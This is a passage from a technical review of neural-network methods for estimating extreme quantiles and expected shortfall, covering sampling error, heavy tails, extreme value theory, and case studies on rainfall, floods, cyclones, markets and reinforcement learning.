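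The 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* also applies the method to rainfall in the continental United States at level 0.99. It estimates how El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affects the wettest months. The data were 647,829 monthly totals for 819 grid points from 1950 to 2015, and the inputs were year, season, latitude, longitude and an index of Pacific sea surface temperature. Yu and colleagues predicted ES with the index set to 1 for El Niño and to 0 for neutral conditions, then averaged the differences over ten training runs and the years 1991 to 2010.

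In winter and spring, El Niño made the north drier and the south wetter, both on average and in the wettest 1% of months. The winter pattern was stronger for ES than for the mean. In southern California and along the Gulf Coast, El Niño was clearly linked to ES but only weakly to the mean. A model of average rainfall would have missed much of this change in flood-prone months.

Nobody knows the true ES here, so the result is supported by its agreement with earlier climate research. There is also less evidence than the number of records would suggest, because neighbouring grid points share the same storms and all 819 points share the same El Niño conditions in a given month. This violates the assumption in the paper's theory that records are independent.

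### Checking a network against the truth

Barrera and colleagues had earlier used two-step regression with the squared error and tested it at higher levels. They trained on 524,288 simulated records, in which losses were normally distributed with a mean and spread that depended on 25 inputs. For the second step, they kept the hidden layers of the quantile network and refitted only its output layer, which took a fraction of a second. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of how much the true value varies between situations.

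| Quantile network | Error in | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one level | Quantile | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.612 |
| | ES | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.536 |
| Level as an input, with a crossing penalty | Quantile | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.151 |
| | ES | 0.037 | 0.068 | 1.900 |
| Interpolation between fixed levels | Quantile | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| | ES | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.126 |

Up to the 0.995 level, the ES estimates were about as accurate as the quantile estimates. At 0.999, the network with the level as an input had a moderate quantile error but a useless ES estimate. Barrera and colleagues attribute the differences in ES accuracy to differences in quantile accuracy, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the single-level network had a larger quantile error and a smaller ES error. A likely cause is the steep side of m. Where losses vary little, even a small underestimate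 of the quantile can leave most losses above it, and at 0.999 each further unit of underestimation adds as much as 999 units to the mean label.

In this test, a formula gave the true ES. For simulators without such a formula, Barrera and colleagues propose a check that needs only two simulated losses per situation. They compute the label for each loss, subtract each label from the network's ES estimate, and multiply the two differences. Because the two losses are independent given x, the noise in the labels cancels on average, and the mean product equals the mean squared distance between the estimate and m(q̂(x)). With only one loss per situation, the squared difference would also include the variance of the labels.

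A similar product measures how far the probability of exceeding q̂(x) is from 1−α. This second check is needed because m(q̂(x)) equals ES only if the quantile is right. The check is weak at extreme levels. At α = 0.999, a quantile that is far too high can miss the intended probability by at most 0.001, however large its error in units of loss. The single-level network had the worst quantile error of four designs at that level but the second-best result on the check. The method also requires two outcomes from the same situation, which a simulator can supply but a historical record of disasters usually can't.

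### Direct training compared with averaging quantiles

Direct training needs records of actual or simulated losses, while averaging works with any model that returns quantiles at requested levels, including a language model that the user can't retrain. However, two-step regression needs an accurate quantile only at α, while averaging needs accurate quantiles from α almost up to 1. The network discussed earlier is correct for the standard example up to level 0.99 but outputs 10 at every higher level, so averaging its outputs gives an ES of 10. With enough records, two-step regression gives 20, because the labels contain the recorded excesses. Anyone with a quantile network and its training records can compute both estimates, and a large gap between them suggests a problem in the tail.

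The methods also respond differently to a single enormous loss. Under the pinball loss, a loss of 1,000 moves a quantile estimate of 10 no further than a loss of 100 does. Quantile training is therefore stable even when the variance is infinite, but the size of the largest losses has little influence on the estimates. Squared error uses their full size, so one record can distort the estimate. The Huber loss lies between the two, and its threshold sets how much the largest losses influence the estimate. Like averaging, direct training returns a finite number even when ES is infinite.

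The main drawback of direct training is that α is fixed in advance. A network trained for ES at 0.99 can't estimate ES at 0.999 or produce the curve of ES over all levels, which shows whether the choice between two actions depends on α. Training several levels together partly addresses this, but the results are mixed. Yu and colleagues found that it helped at levels up to 0.95, while Barrera and colleagues found that it made ES estimates significantly worse.

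A network can always be retrained at a higher level, but it has less data to learn from. With 10,000 records, about 100 labels contain an excess at level 0.99, and the excess is multiplied by 100. At level 0.999, about ten labels contain one, and it is multiplied by 1,000. Yu and colleagues say that their guarantees don't extend to levels that approach 1, where existing methods usually estimate less extreme quantiles first and then extrapolate with a generalized Pareto distribution.

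## How far into the tail do the data support the estimate?

Recorded losses beyond a high quantile, called exceedances, are the only direct evidence about the tail, and their number largely determines how accurate an estimate can be. A heavy tail makes each exceedance less informative, especially for estimating expected shortfall. Neural networks add their own errors, which more records don't always fix.

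### The sampling error of a quantile

Start with n independent records and no inputs, so that sorting the losses is enough to estimate q(τ). Each loss falls below the true quantile with probability τ, so the share of the record below it has a standard deviation of √(τ(1−τ)/n). Dividing by f(q), the probability density of the loss at the quantile, turns this error in probability into an error in the loss:

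standard error of the quantile ≈ √(τ(1−τ)/n) / f(q).

For a Pareto loss, the density at the quantile is (1−τ)/(ξq). Substituting this and dividing by q gives

relative error ≈ ξ × √(τ/(n(1−τ))) ≈ ξ/√k,

where k = n(1−τ) is the expected number of exceedances. For the standard example with 10,000 records:

| Level | True quantile | Expected exceedances | Relative error | Chance of no exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
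| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 10 | 16% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 316 | 0.1 | formula fails | 90% |

The last column is τ^n, or about e^(−k). *Simulation of extreme values with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Allouche, Girard and Gobet, 2026) uses this formula to show that a quantile almost certainly exceeds every observation in the record when k is close to zero.

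Each extra nine in the level requires ten times as many records for the same accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how heavy the tail is. For an exponential loss, the relative error at 0.9999 is only 11%.

The formula is already rough when k is 1. In the standard example, the largest of 10,000 losses has a median of 120 and lies between 58 and 442 in 90% of samples. This range is much wider and more lopsided than 100 plus or minus 50%.

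### Many exceedances, few or none

When more than about 100 exceedances are expected, the relative error is below ξ/10, and a network can learn the quantile from the pinball loss alone. *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks* (2020) proves error bounds for ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, z). The bounds hold even for heavy-tailed losses.

However, many exceedances don't guarantee accuracy. In Barrera and colleagues' test, the single-level network's error was 14 times as large at the 0.999 level as at the 0.99 level, even though about 524 of the simulated losses lay beyond the 99.9% quantile. For those normally distributed losses, sampling error alone would have been only about 2.5 times as large.

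With between one and 100 expected exceedances, the estimate depends on a few records and on how the network smooths between them. The number of exceedances also varies by chance. When ten are expected, the actual number lies between 5 and 15 in about 92% of samples. A learned quantile model can give a rough size for the loss in this range, but a 20% difference between its estimates for two situations is weak evidence that the losses really differ.

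At any level τ above 1 − 1/n, where the n training records have less than one expected exceedance, the answer that minimizes the average pinball loss is the largest recorded loss. The slope of the average pinball loss is the share of recorded losses at or below the answer, minus τ. Below the largest recorded loss, that share is at most 1 − 1/n, so the slope is negative until the answer reaches the largest loss, and positive beyond it. In the standard example, the quantiles at levels 0.99999 and 0.9999999 are 316 and 3,162, but with 10,000 training records the best answer for both is the largest recorded loss, typically about 120. If a network gives a higher answer, the extra amount comes from its design.

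### Thinner data for each situation

A quantile query usually concerns a particular situation x, and only records from similar situations are directly relevant to it. If 10,000 records come from 100 regions in equal numbers, each region has 100 records and one expected exceedance at level 0.99. In the standard example, the relative error for each region is about 50% instead of 5%.

The data thin out faster when there are several inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into four ranges makes 1,024 cells with about ten records each. About nine in ten of those cells would contain no loss beyond their own 99% quantile.

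Networks address this by using the same weights for all situations, so records from one situation influence the estimates for others. This helps if x changes the size of the losses but not the shape of the tail. Suppose L = s(x) × Z, where Z has the same distribution for every x. Dividing each loss by s(x) makes all 10,000 records comparable, and the error at 0.99 falls back to about 5%, plus any error in s(x). Ordinary losses, which are plentiful, are enough to estimate s(x).

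Sharing across situations makes estimates less accurate when the shape of the tail varies in ways the network hasn't learned. Suppose half the situations follow the standard example and the other half have ξ = 0.25, with the same minimum loss of 1. The true 99.9% quantiles are 31.6 and 5.6. A network that treats all situations alike would estimate 22.4, which is 29% too low for the more dangerous half and four times the true value for the other.

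### What heavy tails do to expected shortfall

ES depends on the sizes of the exceedances as well as their number, so its sampling error is larger. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, give a formula for the variance of an ES estimate from a sample. For independent losses in the upper tail, it is approximately

Var[(L − q)+] / (n(1−α)²), where q = q(α).

For a Pareto loss with ξ below 1/2, this works out as

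relative error of ES ≈ (ξ/√k) × √(2(1−ξ)/(1−2ξ)).

With 100 expected exceedances, the error is 2% for the quantile and 3.3% for ES when ξ = 0.2, and 4% and 9.8% when ξ = 0.4. The ES error grows without limit as ξ approaches 1/2, and the ES estimate has infinite variance when ξ is 1/2 or more.

The sample average still converges to ES as long as ξ is below 1, but slowly. For ξ = 0.8, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many records. The errors are also lopsided, because most samples miss the rare enormous losses and a few contain one. For ξ between 1/2 and 1, the theory of stable distributions implies that the share of samples that underestimate ES tends to ξ as the sample size grows, so at ξ = 0.8 about four large samples in five would give an estimate that is too low.

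The estimate tends to fall far below the true ES when few losses exceed the quantile. In the standard example, the true ES at 0.9999 is 200. With 10,000 records, the worst 0.01% is a single loss, so the estimate is the largest loss on record. Across samples, this estimate has a mean of 177 and a median of 120, and it is below 200 in 78% of them.

Estimates from sorted losses are never too high on average, whatever the distribution. Each estimate is the minimum of the sample version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's curve m, and the average of many such minimums can't exceed the minimum of the average curve, which is ES. The bias is tiny with many exceedances, about 0.1% in the standard example at level 0.99 with 10,000 records.

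Banks call this method historical simulation. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Extending the Application of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Calculating Market Risk*, cite work by García-Risueño, who fitted heavy-tailed distributions to market returns, generated synthetic data from the fitted distributions, and found that historical simulation systematically underestimated the ES of those data.

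Gross and colleagues' study shows how few exceedances a bank may have. They forecast ES at level 0.975 for ten-day losses on the S&P 500, using a moving window of 1,264 days. That window appears to contain about 32 exceedances, but the ten-day periods overlap. Only about 126 non-overlapping periods fit in the window, which leaves roughly three independent exceedances. All 13 models they compared failed the study's statistical tests.

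If ξ is 1 or more, ES is infinite, but the sample average stays finite and keeps rising with the record length n, roughly as n^(ξ−1) when ξ is above 1. At ξ = 1.5, a record 100 times as long typically gives an estimate ten times as high.

### Wars, epidemics and data breaches

Several published estimates of ξ for catastrophes are above 1. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars between 1823 and 2003. Among the larger wars, the probability of exceeding x deaths falls roughly as 1/x^0.53, so ξ is about 1.9. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data are lost in a breach, so ξ is about 1.4. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found tails heavy enough for an infinite mean in armed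 conflicts over the past 2,000 years and in major epidemics over the past 2,500.

Real losses, however, have an upper limit. A war can't kill more people than are alive, so its mean death toll is finite and ES exists. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Cirillo and Taleb transform the death tolls so that the limit moves to infinity, fit a heavy tail to the transformed numbers, and convert the result back into a finite mean. This mean is considerably larger than the average death toll of the recorded wars.

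The limit makes ES finite, but ES is still hard to estimate. For wars with more than 100,000 deaths, if ξ = 2 up to a ceiling of 8 billion, the mean death toll is about 56 million. If the ceiling were 800 million, because no war could reach everyone, the mean would be about 18 million. With the higher ceiling, 95% of the mean comes from wars that kill more than 100 million people, more than any recorded war has killed. The value of ES therefore depends mostly on an assumption about events that nobody has observed.

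### Why networks flatten near level 1

Even with unlimited data, an implicit quantile network couldn't match the standard example at every τ, because the true quantile grows without limit as τ approaches 1, while the network's output in any given situation is bounded. The network receives τ only through the cosine embedding. No cosine exceeds 1, so each entry of the embedding stays between zero and a limit set by the weights. The remaining layers form a continuous function, so their output also stays within fixed limits.

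The answers also level off. Write u for 1−τ. When u is small,

cos(πi(1−u)) = (−1)^i × cos(πiu) ≈ (−1)^i × (1 − π²i²u²/2),

so each cosine differs from its final value by an amount proportional to u². ReLU layers can magnify a difference by at most a constant factor. The answer therefore approaches its final value at least as fast as u² shrinks, and its slope at τ = 1 is zero. The true quantile, u^(−1/2), gets steeper without limit.

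Large weights can delay the flattening, but the weights needed soon become extreme. Between levels 0.999 and 0.9999, the highest-frequency of the 64 cosines changes by 0.019 and the true quantile rises by 68. From there to 0.99999, the cosine changes by only 0.0002 and the quantile rises by 216. To match the quantile, the network's output would have to rise about 300 times as steeply with the cosine in the second step as in the first. Polson and Sokolov use 32 cosines instead of 64, which roughly doubles the width of the flat zone.

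Dabney and colleagues also tried learned embeddings, but kept the cosines because they performed best in games. A learned embedding could avoid the zero slope but not the ceiling, because any continuous function of τ on the closed interval from 0 to 1 is bounded. Allouche, Girard and Gobet, in *On the approximation of extreme quantiles with neural networks*, relate the problem to the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that networks can approximate continuous functions on a closed and bounded set. The theorem does not cover a quantile function that goes to infinity at τ = 1.

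One remedy is to give the network an unbounded input, as *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) recommends for networks that generate random samples. For quantile queries, the input could be log(1/(1−τ)). But ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so beyond the last bend the estimate rises linearly with this input, like the quantile function of an exponential loss, which has a light tail. Each additional nine in τ then adds a fixed amount to the estimate but multiplies the true quantile in the standard example by 3.2.

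In their 2026 slides, Allouche and colleagues show the effect on real data. They trained a generative adversarial network on returns of European stock indices. Such a network learns to produce artificial records that a second network can't tell from real ones. The slope of a logarithmic plot of the quantiles above 0.99 estimates ξ. For the Dutch AEX index, the slope was 0.256 in the real returns and 0.086 in the network's output. For the French CAC, it was 0.251 and 0.060. With the AEX figures, the network's ES at 0.99 would be 19% too low even if its 99% quantile were exactly right.

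The same straight lines appear when x moves outside its training range. Suppose damage rises as the cube of wind speed and a network fits this perfectly up to 50 metres per second. If the network continues with the slope it had at 50, its prediction at 70 is 20% too low. The training data don't determine the slope beyond 50, so the error could also be much larger.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

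Weather forecasting provides the most direct experiments on extrapolation, because researchers can remove extreme events from the training data and test on them later. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds its predictions back in for longer forecasts. The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. They removed every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from one copy, which excluded roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. They removed equally many samples at random from a second copy but kept the strong cyclones. Two more copies each lacked strong cyclones in a single ocean basin. They trained five networks from different random starts on each of the four copies and on the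 full data, for a total of 25.

The test set was 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Removing training data at random had no such effect, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the cause. All the networks were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so average scores didn't reveal the problem.

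In the single-basin versions, training on other situations helped more when the storms had similar mechanics than when they only had similar pressures. A network trained without any strong cyclones from the Western Pacific could still forecast some there, and did about as well as the fully trained network for 3 of 13 storms. Storms outside the tropics helped much less. The training data contained many of them with pressures below 988 hPa, but wind and pressure are related differently in those storms.

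FourCastNet gives one forecast instead of a distribution, and training with squared error pulls such a forecast towards the mean. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the mean looks too low on events selected for being extreme. They therefore tested four AI systems that each produce an ensemble, or set of many forecasts, against the leading physics-based ensemble. They compared forecasts of temperature and wind over land in 2022 with local records from 1979 to 2021, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms.

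For heat two days ahead, the four AI systems scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two local standard deviations beyond it. This is evidence against a general inability of AI systems to forecast beyond local records. However, only 28 cases exceeded the higher threshold, and much of the AI advantage came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 cases themselves, the error of one AI system, WeatherNext 2, was 18% larger than that of the physics-based ensemble.

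Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a clearer advantage for AI models on the records themselves. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. For records measured at weather stations, the shares were 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50% to 52% for the AI systems. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in the network's training data, as the cyclones in another basin did.

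Cyclone strength remains harder to predict. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated ensembles on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN and the other AI system in that comparison both tended to underestimate peak winds, which usually matter more than position for estimating ES.

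### Tail risk from generated samples

Some networks generate artificial losses, and the user sorts these to estimate ES. A million artificial losses contain plenty of exceedances, but they carry no more information about the tail than the real records behind them. Zhao and colleagues tested such networks on the profits and losses of 65 trading strategies, with 1,000 generated samples per estimate. The average relative error in the quantile and ES at level 0.95 was:

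| Method | Simulated market | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Diffusion network, one saved version | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Diffusion network, 20 saved versions pooled | 3.7% | about 11% |
| Adversarial network, one saved version | 17.3% | 29.9% |
| Adversarial network, 20 saved versions pooled | 16.6% | 28.5% |

The real-market networks trained on 6,300 records, of which about 315 lie beyond the 95% quantile. A shortage of records that far out therefore can't explain most of the 22% error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to training that concentrates on typical outcomes, so the tail shifts from one saved version of the network to the next. To correct for this, they pool samples from many saved versions. Pooling halved the diffusion network's error, but only to about the level of historical simulation, which needs no network.

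Pooling removes only the errors that vary between versions. On average, 85% of the adversarial network's saved versions erred in the same direction, so pooling barely helped. If every version lacks the same part of the tail, the error in ES remains no matter how many samples the user draws.

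## Can extreme value theory carry the estimate beyond the data?

Estimating the part of the tail that is missing from the records requires an assumption. Extreme value theory offers the assumption that, above a high enough threshold, most loss distributions resemble curves from a single two-parameter family. A forecaster can fit this family to the recorded losses just above the threshold, then extend the fitted curve to levels where there are no records.

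### The theorem and its conditions

Choose a threshold u and consider the excesses L − u of the losses above it. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, proved that as u rises towards the largest possible loss, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the loss. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u − σ/ξ. The standard example fits exactly, because above u = 10 the probability is (1 + y/10)^(−2), which is a GPD with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 5.

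The theorem's main condition is that, as the threshold rises, the suitably rescaled excesses converge to a distribution that isn't a single point. That limit must then be a GPD. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet the condition. The hazard with losses of 0, 50 and 1,000 does not, because every excess over 50 is exactly 950. A loss whose probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/log x, a tail heavier than any power law, also fails the condition.

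The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be.

### From the excesses to expected shortfall

With a learned quantile model, the recipe has four steps:

1. Train the network with the pinball loss at a moderately high level τ₀, and use its answer for each situation as the threshold u.
2. Collect the excesses of the records above their thresholds, and find the σ and ξ that make those excesses most probable.
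3. Extrapolate the quantile to the level of interest: q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1−τ₀)/(1−τ))^ξ − 1].
4. Compute ES(τ) = (q(τ) + σ − ξu)/(1−ξ), provided ξ is below 1.

The last formula relies on a property that *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) calls threshold stability. If the excesses over u follow a GPD, so do the excesses over any higher threshold, with the same ξ. Raising the threshold from u to q(τ) changes only the scale, from σ to σ + ξ(q(τ) − u). The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1−ξ, so dividing the new scale by 1−ξ gives the mean excess over q(τ). Adding this to q(τ) gives the formula.

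Suppose u = 10 at level 0.99, with σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5. At level 0.999, the ratio in step 3 is 10, so the quantile is 10 + 10 × (√10 − 1) = 31.6. ES is then (31.6 + 5 − 5)/0.5, or about 63, which matches the standard example.

Many papers use the shorter formula q(τ)/(1−ξ), which is exact here only because σ equals ξu. With ξ = 0.3 and the same σ, it gives 38 instead of 41. For an exponential loss, it returns only the quantile and omits the expected excess above it.

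### How much depends on the tail index

The next table keeps u = 10 and σ = 5 and changes only ξ.

| ξ | Quantile at 0.999 | ES at 0.999 | ES at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26.6 | 41 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 38.7 | 122 | 601 |

The quantile at 0.999 varies by less than half, but ES triples because it depends on ξ both through the quantile and through the division by 1−ξ. At the next level out, ES varies almost sevenfold.

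These values of ξ are hard to tell apart. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1+ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 100 excesses and a true ξ of 0.5, that is 0.15, so nearly one sample in five gives an estimate below 0.3 or above 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 900 excesses, or 90,000 records at level 0.99.

Errors in the scale σ offset a little of this, since samples that overstate ξ tend to understate σ. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, fit ν = σ(1+ξ) instead of σ because the error in ν is nearly uncorrelated with the error in ξ. If ν is held at its true value of 7.5, ES at 0.999 ranges from 49 when ξ is one standard error too low to 92 when it is one standard error too high. With σ fixed instead, the range would be 45 to 100.

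For heavier tails, the fitted ES can be infinite even though the true ES is finite. This happens when the estimated ξ is 1 or more. If the true ξ is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18 and is 1 or more in about 13% of samples.

### Networks that output the tail

Pasche and Engelke's extreme quantile regression network (EQRN) lets the tail depend on the input x. One model supplies the threshold u(x), and a second network, trained only on the excesses, outputs ν(x) and ξ(x). It minimizes the negative log of the GPD density, so it learns the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. It also receives u(x) as an input, which consistently improved accuracy in their simulations. The threshold for each training record has to come from a model that wasn't trained on that record, or the excesses will be misleading.

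They found that restricting ξ to a range such as −0.5 to 0.7 made training more stable, and they consider that range wide enough for almost all practical cases. But that range would exclude the values above 1 that researchers have estimated for wars and data breaches.

In simulations with ten inputs, EQRN was more accurate than every competing method in all three designs, and its lead grew as the quantile level rose towards 0.9999. The test was somewhat favourable, because Pasche and Engelke gave all the Pareto-based methods the true threshold quantiles, so the results exclude errors in estimating them, and because the true ξ ranged only from about 0.10 to 0.33.

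Their main application is flooding on the river Aare in Bern. The data are 31,046 daily averages of the river's flow from 1930 to 2014, and the inputs are the previous ten days of flow at Bern and at a station upstream, plus rainfall at six places. They trained the network on 1930 to 1958 and tested it on the remaining years. Each day, the network forecast the flow that the next day would exceed with a probability of 1 in 36,500, the daily equivalent of a 100-year flood.

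In August 2005, Bern had its largest flood since records began. On the day before the river first passed the fixed 100-year level, the network estimated the probability of this at 920 times its usual value. If the usual value is 1 in 36,500, that is about 2.5%. A rule that issued a warning whenever the probability reached 100 times its usual value would have warned of all four episodes above the 100-year level in the test period. It would have issued about 1.3 warnings a year, or some 74 over nearly 57 years, so the great majority would have been false alarms. Even accurate forecasts would produce many false alarms at this threshold, because a hundredfold increase still leaves the probability below 0.3%. Across the whole test period, the river exceeded the forecast quantiles slightly more often than predicted.

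### Pareto tails in reinforcement learning

Two later methods attach a Pareto tail to the quantile networks that estimate future costs in risk-averse reinforcement learning. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network's quantile estimates up to level 0.96 and draws the higher ones from a fitted GPD. The method was tested on simulated robots that had a 5% chance at each step of being penalized for moving too fast or leaning too far. The table gives the share of steps on which the robots exceeded the limit.

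| Robot | With Pareto tail | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% |

The gains in the quantity the programs were optimising were much less clear. For HalfCheetah, the average reward in the worst 5% of outcomes was 157 with the Pareto tail and 148 with the best alternative, each with a standard deviation of about 11 across five training runs. Walker2d crossed its limit less often but by about twice as much.

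The GPD in this method adds no information about the tail, because Somavaji NS and colleagues fit it to the network's own quantiles above 0.96. If those quantiles flatten near level 1, the fitted ξ will be too low. They also offer a proof that the Pareto tail reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. At level 0.999, their formulas imply a reduction of 96%, but the comparison assumes that the threshold is known and that every sample comes from the tail. Only 4% of real records lie above the 0.96 quantile, and accounting for that lowers the reduction to about 2%. The GPD's real benefit comes from using all the excesses to estimate just two parameters, and it depends on the GPD being the right shape.

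*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to hedge a bank's stock options, with a Pareto tail for the worst 5% of outcomes. The researchers compared this version with a plain quantile network in 5,000 simulated scenarios. When the stock was very volatile and the objective was to limit ES at 0.99, the Pareto tail reduced the 99% quantile of the losses from 14.6 to 13.0, while the mean loss rose slightly, from 5.25 to 5.35. The plain network did slightly better at two of the other volatility levels. The researchers chose the 5% boundary from four candidates based on performance in test scenarios, which may overstate the benefit of the Pareto tail.

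Their network can only output a ξ between 0 and 1, so its estimate of ES is always finite, even when the true ES is not.

A restriction on ξ is easier to defend when it follows from the problem. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies the GPD to the errors of a neural network. Such errors typically have an upper limit, so ξ can't be positive. Standard estimators often return a positive ξ anyway, so the paper derives an estimator that rules out positive values.

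Neither reinforcement-learning study tests a truly heavy tail. The robots' penalties have a fixed size, and the simulated stock price follows Brownian motion, which produces no power-law tail.

### Forecasting the next peak

A single ES estimate doesn't show how uncertain ξ is. Padoan and Rizzelli instead forecast the distribution of the next loss, given that it exceeds a high threshold. The mean of this distribution is an estimate of ES, and its quantiles give a range for the loss itself. In their Bayesian version, the forecast averages over many pairs of σ and ξ, weighted by a prior distribution and by how well each pair fits the excesses. They prove that the forecasts become accurate as the number of excesses grows, even for thresholds beyond the data.

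They applied this to 3,140 summer days in Milan, of which 169 were hotter than 34°C. The estimated ξ was about −0.3, so the fitted temperatures have a ceiling. Maximum likelihood put the ceiling at 38.8°C, half a degree above the record of 38.3°C. Taken literally, that fit makes 39°C impossible. The Bayesian interval for the ceiling ran from 38.4°C to 42.5°C. For 12 August 2024, the 95% forecast interval was 35.6°C to 37.9°C with maximum likelihood and 34.6°C to 38.9°C with the Bayesian method. The actual peak was 36°C.

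For heavy tails, the choice of prior determines whether the Bayesian estimate of ES is finite, regardless of the data. If the prior gives any weight to values of ξ of 1 or more, the averaged forecast has an infinite mean, however unlikely the data make those values. Padoan and Rizzelli's theorem for ES therefore requires a prior that excludes those values and gives little weight to values just below 1. A uniform prior that stops at 1 isn't enough, because the average of 1/(1−ξ) is still infinite.

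Their second application shows how much the estimate of ξ can depend on the modelling. For daily losses on the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2019, they estimated ξ at about 0.35, which means that far into the tail, ES is about 1.5 times the quantile. When they used a standard volatility model to rescale the returns from the last four of those years, the estimate rose to about 1, the value at which ES becomes infinite. The estimates cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but a bank would have to choose one.

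Chaouch and Bouchentouf (2026), in *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves*, also rescale returns before fitting a tail, but they let the spread depend on the previous day's full price curve. Their model gives the rescaled returns a finite variance, which keeps ξ below 1/2. They compared five models over a decade of forecasts for a US share fund. At the 99.5% level, theirs came closest to the intended rate of exceedances, and in periods of market stress it was the only one to pass both of their tests of exceedance timing. In calm markets it was far too cautious, and a simpler volatility model with a Pareto tail had a better average joint score for the quantile and ES.

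### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the GPD a better approximation to the excesses, but leaves fewer of them for estimating its parameters. Analysts can't choose a threshold by comparing likelihoods, because each threshold produces a different set of excesses. Instead, they usually try a range of thresholds and look for a stretch where the estimate of ξ stays steady.

If the tail varies with the situation, there is more reason to lower the threshold, because each ξ is estimated from fewer excesses. If 100 excesses come equally from four kinds of situation, each with its own ξ, the standard error of each ξ doubles to 0.3. One standard error either side of ξ = 0.5 is then 0.2 to 0.8, which with σ = 5 gives an ES at 0.999 between 35 and 201. Pasche and Engelke found that the best threshold in their simulated time series was the 80% quantile, much lower than is usual without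 inputs, and they suggest that a flexible network absorbs some of the misfit this causes. Using the same ξ for all situations avoids the larger standard error, but the estimate is wrong wherever the tails differ.

Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Extreme Events*, avoid searching for the right threshold by fitting a GPD above the 95% quantile and then correcting the final estimate. They find the correction by splitting the dataset into seven parts, extrapolating from each part, and comparing the result with the quantile observed in the other six. Their score penalised underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. With 9,000 records from a Student t distribution, the correction reduced the average penalty from 3.2 to 2.0, and the method gave the most accurate extreme quantile in a 2023 competition. But it can only correct errors that show up within the range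 of the full dataset.

Convergence to the GPD can also be very slow. Padoan and Rizzelli prove that the gap between the true excess distribution and its best-matching GPD shrinks at a rate that depends on the loss distribution, which nobody knows in practice. For example, if the logarithm of a loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, ξ is 0 in the limit. But just above the 99% quantile, the excesses look like those of a tail with ξ = 0.62, and at the one-in-a-million level the apparent ξ is still 0.36. A GPD matched to the shape of the tail at the 99% quantile gives an ES of about 5,900 at level 0.9999, but the true value is about 3,200. This error would not be visible in the data, because the GPD fits well where there are records.

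### When the mechanism changes

Extrapolating from moderately large losses to enormous ones assumes that the same kind of process produces both. If the mechanism changes, the estimate can become worthless, whereas slow convergence distorts it gradually. For example, an accident that stays local may have little in common, after the first hour, with one that begins to spread by itself, as when a laboratory leak starts an epidemic.

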